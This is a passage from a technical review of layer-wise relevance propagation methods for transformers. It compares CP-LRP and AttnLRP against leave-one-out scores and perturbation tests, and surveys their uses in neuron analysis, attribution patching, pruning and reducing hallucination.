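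| Method | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did on SST, and the two were about equal on IMDB. AttnLRP did better on the perturbation test on SST, but only by 0.04. AttnLRP was better at finding words whose removal lowers the score, while CP-LRP was better at finding words that can be removed with little effect.

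The first row of the table weakens the case for leave-one-out as a standard. On IMDB, ranking tokens by leave-one-out scores gave an area less than half that of either LRP method, probably because the scores ignore interactions. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", and either word alone is enough for the full negative score, removing just one changes nothing. Both words therefore have a leave-one-out score of zero, although removing both would change the prediction. Long reviews contain more repetition, and You and colleagues suggest that correlated words explain the smaller difference on IMDB. Sarpong and Commey describe removing a feature from the full input as a Shapley estimate that uses only one of the many possible combinations of other features.

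Even a single attention head shows why relevance and leave-one-out scores differ. When a token is masked, the other attention weights grow until they add up to 1 again. For a head with output $y$, this gives

$$y - y_{\setminus i} = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,(v_i - y) .$$

The attention head in the earlier example has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, values of 4 and −1, and an output of 2.75. Removing the first token changes the output to −1, and removing the second changes it to 4, so the leave-one-out scores are 3.75 and −1.25. CP-LRP assigns 3 and −0.25. The scores differ because leave-one-out compares a token's value with the head's output, while CP-LRP compares it with zero. AttnLRP makes both comparisons, because half of its relevance goes to the values and the softmax rule measures the rest against the output. Its correlation with leave-one-out on SST is still low, which suggests that other errors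 outweigh any advantage from including the comparison with the output.

You and colleagues blame the softmax rule. To find out where it does harm, they switched from AttnLRP to frozen attention weights in some of BERT's 12 layers at a time:

| Layers with frozen weights | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
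| 1 to 7 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The benefit in the middle and late layers is clear on SST, where freezing only the second half of the layers gives a higher correlation than freezing all layers. But on IMDB, freezing the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and freezing the first seven to nine gives the best results. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because freezing the weights also sends all the relevance to the values.

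On SST, freezing the first layer in addition to the other eleven reduces the area from 0.98 to 0.79. This drop of 0.19 from changing one layer is much larger than the 0.04 difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so that difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

### Why the tests disagree

The conflict is clearest in the IMDB results. Freezing the last two layers makes relevance agree less with leave-one-out scores but more with the perturbation test, on the same model and reviews, so neither version is best by both tests. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single word. A perturbation test removes many words in succession, so it partly accounts for interactions between words, but most of its inputs are unnatural. The subject–verb test removes nothing and checks whether the model's evidence is on the words that should matter grammatically.

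A method can pass that kind of test without explaining the output. In 2022 Leila Arras and others found that the z+-rule marks the right object when a network answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a similar network and compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong one. The maps hardly changed. They did change with the question, because the question affects which parts of the picture match it inside the network. The rule could therefore mark the right object regardless of which answer it was supposed to explain. Likewise, a method that always marked the subject of a sentence would get a perfect rank in the subject–verb test, whichever verb form it explained. This may be why the plain gradient does so well on BERT, although it does not divide the score.

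The method of removing words also affects the results. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations based on attention and gradients in seven language models, using two ways of removing text. Deletion made the explanations look more faithful on short reviews, but less faithful on long ones for most models. In 18 of 56 English test settings with deletion, explanations did worse than chance, mostly because gradients ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest. Agreement with human explanations did not correlate with faithfulness to the model. Tests that take their correct answers from people or grammar may therefore not measure faithfulness, although *ICE* did not include LRP.

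Other comparisons from 2026 found smaller differences between the two transformer methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that they performed comparably in explaining language model errors on realistic tasks. In one case, where a model had to write a travel plan for Japan without using commas, both methods gave high relevance to words such as "not allowed" and "commas", though AttnLRP concentrated more on them. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied perturbation tests to transformers that process gene activity in individual cells. AttnLRP had the best score in two of three comparisons, ahead of the rule with frozen attention weights (1.283 against 1.198, and 5.140 against 4.948), and that rule had the best score in the third (1.085 against 0.945). Integrated Gradients scored close to both in the first comparison and far below them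 in the others.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same reference and the same notion of removal. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each factor if the reference is (0, 0), but everything to $x_2$ if the reference is (1, 0). Both results are correct for the reference used. Test results also depend on the reference and the notion of removal, so the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP should depend on what someone wants to know.

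### Implementation invariance

If experiments can't settle the matter, one might look for properties that every good explanation should have. One candidate is implementation invariance, under which equivalent networks must receive the same explanation. You and colleagues show with a product of three numbers that AttnLRP violates it. Let the numbers be 2, 3 and 4, so the output and its relevance are both 24. The uniform rule halves the relevance at each multiplication:

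| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The leave-one-out score of each number is 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

The same thing can happen in linear attention, a variant without the softmax. Its output is $QK^\top V$, where the matrices contain the queries, keys and values, and one can compute either $QK^\top$ or $K^\top V$ first. You et al. built both versions with the same weights to classify small images of handwritten digits. The networks made identical predictions, but their AttnLRP heatmaps had an average correlation of only 0.79. The heatmaps' correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07.

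This is a real defect, but its importance for ordinary transformers is uncertain. In standard attention, the softmax sits between the two products and fixes their order. You et al. also did not run this test on CP-LRP, which has a similar problem. CP-LRP gives all of a product's relevance to whichever factor is treated as the value, but the function itself doesn't determine which factor that is.

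Invariance isn't sufficient either. Integrated Gradients satisfies it by design, and it produced identical heatmaps for the two linear-attention networks. But those heatmaps had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, and on the film reviews the correlation was about zero.

It can be useful for an explanation to depend on how the model is implemented. For kernel k-means, there was a good reason to prefer the network that starts with a linear layer. In a transformer, however, the order of operations usually reflects what runs fast on a graphics card, which is no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

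You and colleagues suggest merging the operations of an attention block before propagating relevance through it. In convolutional networks, researchers already merge batch normalisation (a rescaling that is fixed after training) with the neighbouring convolution. For the product of three numbers, merging would mean applying the uniform rule once to all three factors, so each gets 8 in either order. A whole attention block would need a new rule, which You and colleagues leave to future work.

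### Objections to deep Taylor decomposition

Many LRP rules, including parts of AttnLRP, owe their justification to deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf argue that this theory can't support them.

Their first objection concerns the distance to the reference point. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is exact only within the region around the input where the gradient stays the same. They proved that expanding each layer separately does not enlarge this region. They also computed the reference points for 1,000 inputs to a small random three-layer network. Under the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 39% of the points had the same gradient as the original input. At 14% of the points, the network's output was exactly the same as at the input, so the comparison could not explain the output.

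The second objection is that the theory either adds nothing or permits everything. If the reference points stay the same when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer expansion reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}) ,$$

which is Gradient × Input measured from $\tilde{x}$ instead of zero. If they move with the input, the way they move also affects the relevance in the layers below. The z+-rule is of this kind. In the first section's example, its reference point for the input (3, 1) is (1, 1), but for (3, 2) it is (2, 2). The theory does not restrict this movement, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one could justify any explanation by choosing suitable reference points.

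In practice, LRP avoids the second problem by treating the factor $c_k$ as constant. This approximation ignores the movement, and the theory gives no bound on the resulting error. The objections therefore weaken the argument that LRP is reliable because it has a mathematical derivation, but they do not affect the results of perturbation tests or the proof that CP-LRP and AttnLRP equal Gradient × Input on a modified model. Given that equivalence, one must justify modifying the model by freezing a normalisation factor or halving a gradient.

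*Playing the Network Backward* uses a two-player game to derive LRP's general αβ-rule, which deep Taylor decomposition had left without a derivation. The rule results when both players follow their best strategies and the game also rewards them for spreading their choices. The paper does not settle how to treat attention. In the vision transformer, letting the ordinary gradient pass through the attention block, instead of holding the attention weights fixed, reduced localisation from 0.711 to 0.624. This supports holding the weights fixed over using an uncorrected gradient, but the comparison did not include AttnLRP, which corrects the gradient.

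### When relevance is well defined

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* analyzes the quantity LRP computes in terms of walks, which are paths through the network that visit one neuron in each layer. The relevance of a walk is a product of shares, one for each step down. The relevance of a set of walks is the sum of the relevances of its members, and all walks together have a relevance of 1. Relevance therefore follows the rules of probability, except that it can be negative.

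The two-neuron network from the first section has four walks. Its score of 6 consists of 4 from the first neuron and 2 from the second, so their shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Under the basic rule, the first neuron passes on the fractions 1.5 and −0.5, and the second passes on −3 and 4:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ → first neuron → output | 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 |
| $x_2$ → first neuron → output | −0.5 × 2/3 = −1/3 |
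| $x_1$ → second neuron → output | −3 × 1/3 = −1 |
| $x_2$ → second neuron → output | 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 |

The walks from $x_1$ add up to 0 and those from $x_2$ add up to 1, which agrees with the earlier relevances of 0 and 6. The ordinary heatmap therefore does not show the two strong paths from $x_1$, because they cancel.

The definition requires the contributions to each neuron to have a positive sum, and the same for the output scores. Otherwise the shares are undefined or change sign. AttnLRP's softmax rule does not meet this condition. In the example head, the matches contribute −0.21 and 0 to the second attention weight, so their sum is negative even though the weight is 0.25. Counting the softmax's hidden bias of 0.46 as another input would make the sum positive.

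Joint relevance was tested by removing neurons from two layers, separately and together, and measuring the part of the effect that depends on both. In a small digit classifier, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.95 with this shared part, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the two groups' ordinary relevances. For pairs of channels in VGG-16, the correlation was 0.53, compared with almost zero for the sum.

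For products, the framework needs a coefficient for each factor that sets how much relevance it receives. A coefficient of 0 for the attention weights and 1 for the values corresponds to CP-LRP. Relevance is well defined once the coefficients are chosen, but the framework gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

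## Relevance of neurons, heads and circuits

LRP passes relevance back through every layer, so a single backward pass also gives the relevance of each internal neuron. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the neurons have relevances of 4 and 2, which add up to the score of 6. Switching either neuron off lowers the score by exactly its relevance, because only a weighted sum follows them. In a deeper network, the change passes through more nonlinear layers, so the drop can differ from the relevance. Switching off one of two interchangeable neurons may change nothing even if both have high relevance, as with redundant words in leave-one-out scoring. Relevance can therefore suggest which parts of a model matter for an output, but confirming this takes an intervention, in which the part is changed and the model is run again.

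The neurons that can receive relevance in a transformer depend on which parts of the computation the propagation rule freezes. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to neurons that compute queries and keys, or to those that compute a frozen gate or expert-routing weight. AttnLRP can assign relevance to all of these. Both methods can assign relevance to the values, the outputs of attention heads and the main path through the feed-forward layers.

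### Reading a neuron

Achtibat and colleagues use AttnLRP to find out what individual feed-forward neurons do. Each neuron has an activation $z_n$ and a fixed vector of output weights $w_n$. Apart from a bias, the layer adds $\sum_n z_n w_n$ to the token's representation.

They first rank the neurons by their relevance to a prediction. For a neuron near the top, they search a collection of texts for the passages that activate it most. They then run AttnLRP again, starting from the neuron's activation instead of the model's output, to find the words in those passages that activate it. They also compare $w_n$ with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token, which shows the words the neuron makes more likely.

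The main example comes from Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons was neuron 3948 in layer 17. The texts that activated it most were about cold, such as a sentence giving January's average temperature as −6 °C. Its output weights favoured "freezing" (1.07), "Arctic" (0.76), "skiing" (0.55) and "Rudolph" (0.39). For another prompt, about children who love sugar, the most relevant neuron was neuron 5687 in layer 18, whose output weights favoured words for sweets.

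When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the sweets neuron, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, which responds to dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

These results confirm what the neurons write into the output, but they are weak evidence for the relevance ranking. Amplifying a neuron adds more of its output vector, so a neuron that promotes words for sweets should make the model produce them if amplified enough, even if it had no relevance to the original prompt. The candy-store result also combines two changes, so it doesn't show the effect of switching off the cold neuron alone. A better test of the ranking would be to switch off only that neuron, over many prompts, and compare the result with switching off other equally active neurons.

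### Estimating the effect of a swap

Activation patching is a common way to test internal parts. It runs a model on two similar prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. This gives the exact effect of the swap, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. If a component has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the other, the estimated change in an output measure $L$ is

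$$(a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} .$$

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. This coefficient, $\rho_i$, is a neuron's relevance per unit of activation, which the first section called $c$. The estimate becomes $(a' - a)^\top \rho$ and still takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

A normalisation layer shows how the two estimates differ. RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45). Let $L$ be the first output, and swap in another vector:

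| Vector swapped in | True change | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −0.89 | −0.36 | −0.89 |
| (6, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.34 |

RelP treats the normalisation factor as a constant, which is exactly right if the new vector has the same length as the old one. If only the length changes, this assumption is wrong and the gradient is more accurate. Two prompts that differ only in a few names probably produce vectors of similar length, which would favour RelP.

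Jafari and colleagues tested the estimates on indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads a text like "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". The second prompt swaps the roles of the two people, and $L$ is the difference between the logits of the two names. For 100 pairs of prompts, they calculated the correlation between each set of estimates and the exact effects from activation patching. The table lists the gradient's correlation first, then RelP's. The residual stream is the set of token vectors that the residual connections carry from block to block.

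| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
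| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |

RelP's estimates were closer to the exact effects in 23 of the 24 comparisons. This is unusually direct evidence for LRP, because activation patching measures what the model does after a change. The gains were largest in the feed-forward layers and the residual stream, and usually small for attention outputs, where the gradient already worked well. However, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The comparisons also used only one narrow task, so we can't tell from them how well the estimates hold for other behaviours.

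The results don't show whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP is better. Jafari and colleagues list freezing the attention weights as a possible rule, but they used no special rule for attention in their experiments. They detached the normalisation factors and part of each activation function, and halved the gradients of gates in models that have them. The improvement therefore came from rules for parts of the model other than the attention weights, much as most of the gain in the 2022 tests of CP-LRP came from the LayerNorm rule.

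Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, in this case subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. They selected features using 300 sentences and tested the circuits on 100 others by replacing everything outside the circuit with average values, except in the first third of the model, which they left out of the test.

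In the intervention, about 100 features were enough by themselves to produce most of the model's performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to produce half of it. RelP's circuits preserved about as much performance as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate.

RelP can also estimate the effect of the opposite swap, which puts activations from the original prompt into the run on the altered one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of language model circuits, uses RelP this way. It computes the coefficients on the altered prompt because that run receives the new activations.

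### Heads that read and heads that remember

When a language model's prompt includes a document, the model can answer a question from the document or from what it learned in training. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads used for each. In one condition, the document contained a false answer, so a model that gave this answer must have taken it from the document. In the other, the model had no document and answered correctly from memory.

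They explained each answer with AttnLRP and added up the positive relevance of each head's output. A head's score is its average relevance with the false documents minus its average relevance without any document:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{document}}[R_h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{memory}}[R_h] .$$

They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest scores parametric heads. Each group made up 10% to 15% of a model's heads.

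Switching off heads confirmed that these groups matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 20 of the selected heads lowered recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced) by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting. Removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, while removing random heads barely changed it. Kahardipraja and colleagues selected the heads on one set of questions, and removing them also lowered recall on another. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights.

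Removing the heads shows that a model needs them, but not what they do. To test what they do, Kahardipraja and colleagues gave Llama a prompt that ended in a question about a person's life, and took the outputs of 40 heads that seemed to read the question. They doubled these outputs and inserted them into prompts with other biographies and no question. Llama then answered the missing question in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the question, compared with 6% to 25% in a random control. This is much stronger evidence than the Phi-1.5 example, because it covers many prompts and the inserted outputs carried a question rather than a particular answer.

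### Pruning by relevance

Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller. It also tests relevance scores directly, because removing the least relevant parts should do little harm if the scores are right. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) averaged the relevance of individual weights over 128 texts and removed half of the weights in each row of a model's weight matrices, without retraining. They compared LRP with Wanda, a simpler method that scores weights by their size and the activations they multiply.

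| Method | TinyLlama | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 48.7 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| Smallest weights removed | 41.4 | 51.3 | 38.8 |
| Wanda | 45.5 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| LRP | 44.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 |

The numbers are average accuracy in percent on a range of tasks. LRP and Wanda both found weights that the models could mostly do without, but Wanda was slightly better and needs no backward pass. Hatefi and colleagues report that LRP outperforms Wanda when it can average over more texts.

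LRP was more useful for isolating a single behaviour. On indirect object identification in OPT-125M, a small language model, it found smaller circuits than Wanda, gradients or activations, so more of the model could be removed before accuracy fell. This makes sense because relevance explains a particular output, while Wanda's scores don't depend on the output.

The same scores can help remove unwanted behaviour. Hatefi and colleagues collected 93 prompts to which OPT had given highly toxic answers, and subtracted each neuron's relevance on these prompts from its relevance on ordinary text. A neuron with relevance of 0.2 on ordinary text and 0.9 on toxic prompts would score −0.7. They removed the neurons with the most negative scores first. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers concerned, clearly lowered the average toxicity without raising perplexity, a measure of how badly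 the model predicts ordinary text. Removing about 7,000 individual weights similarly reduced repetitive answers.

Removing the selected neurons reduced toxicity, which supports the selection, but the reported drop may overstate the effect. Hatefi and colleagues measured toxicity on the same prompts they had used to choose the neurons. They had also picked these prompts because the answers were extremely toxic, so almost any change to the answers would tend to lower the average. The comparison with Wanda and gradients partly controls for this, since removing the neurons selected by those methods had less effect. Measuring toxicity on new prompts would be a better test.

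Stable perplexity is also weak evidence that pruning did no other harm. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning by importance for the final answer destroyed models' reasoning accuracy while perplexity barely changed. It also found that causal importance could not be localized to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel. This is a reason to be cautious about explanations based on one neuron, such as that of the cold neuron in Phi-1.5.

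### Neurons for a language

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) looks for neurons in Llama 2-7B that matter more for one language than for others. It uses AttnLRP to compute the relevance of feed-forward neurons on English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts, then selects neurons whose relevance has high kurtosis for one language and low kurtosis for the others. Kurtosis is high if a neuron's relevance is usually close to its average but occasionally far from it.

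To test the selection, they masked the selected neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after masking these neurons and after masking the same number of random neurons.

| Neurons masked | Drop in that language | Largest drop in another language | Drop in that language, random neurons |
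|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 9.1 (Vietnamese) | 3.3 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 3.8 (Vietnamese) | 3.1 |
| Vietnamese | 14.9 | 10.6 (English) | 1.2 |

The selected neurons clearly mattered for English and Vietnamese. Removing the neurons chosen by an older method, which selects them by how often they are active, changed almost nothing. For Chinese, masking the selected neurons did less damage than masking random ones. This result contradicts Le and Li's claim that their method beat both baselines in every setting.

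The evidence that the neurons are specific to a language is weaker still. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the unmasked model scored only 45.8% in English and 37.2% in Vietnamese. Masking the "English" neurons removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English and three quarters of it in Vietnamese. This confirmed that the neurons identified by relevance are important, but many of them seem to be important for several languages.

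### Using relevance to reduce hallucination

Models that take images or sound as well as text sometimes describe things that aren't there. A common explanation is that they rely too much on the text and on common patterns in language. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) tried to correct this by changing the relevance itself while the model writes. Their method, LIME, shares its name with an older, unrelated explanation method.

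Before each new token, LIME adjusts the keys and values in the model's attention layers to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log \frac{\exp(R_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(R_k/\tau)} ,$$

where $R_i$ is a token's relevance under AttnLRP, $P$ is the set of image or sound tokens, $k$ runs over all input tokens and τ is a temperature. This pushes relevance away from the text. A second term keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones. The model's weights stay the same, and LIME discards its adjustments after each token. It typically takes seven optimisation steps per token, each of which has to differentiate through the relevance calculation, so it slows generation down considerably.

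LIME raised the accuracy of the image–text model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The best of five other methods reached 87.0%. In longer descriptions, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of present objects that were mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. LIME also raised the accuracy of Qwen2-Audio on questions about sounds from 56.2% to 63.4% in the easiest of three settings.

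Better answers alone don't show that the shift in relevance was responsible, because any adjustment of keys and values might help. Allouche and Keshet therefore changed the target and direction of the adjustment and kept everything else the same:

| Adjustment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More relevance on random tokens | 83.4% |
| More relevance on all image tokens (LIME) | 90.4% |
| More relevance on the object in question | 92.1% |
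| Less relevance on all image tokens | 82.7% |
| Less relevance on the object in question | 79.8% |

This is a good control, since a random target gave no real benefit and reversing the direction did harm. The order of the results also fits the idea that the model needs to use the part of the image where the object is. But this experiment only included questions about objects that were present, so an adjustment that simply made the model answer "yes" more often would also have raised the accuracy. That can't explain the gains on the full benchmark, which also asks about absent objects, but Allouche and Keshet did not run the controls there. The intervention confirms that directing relevance to the image helps the model recognise what is in it, but it is less certain whether the same mechanism stops the model from reporting objects that aren't there.
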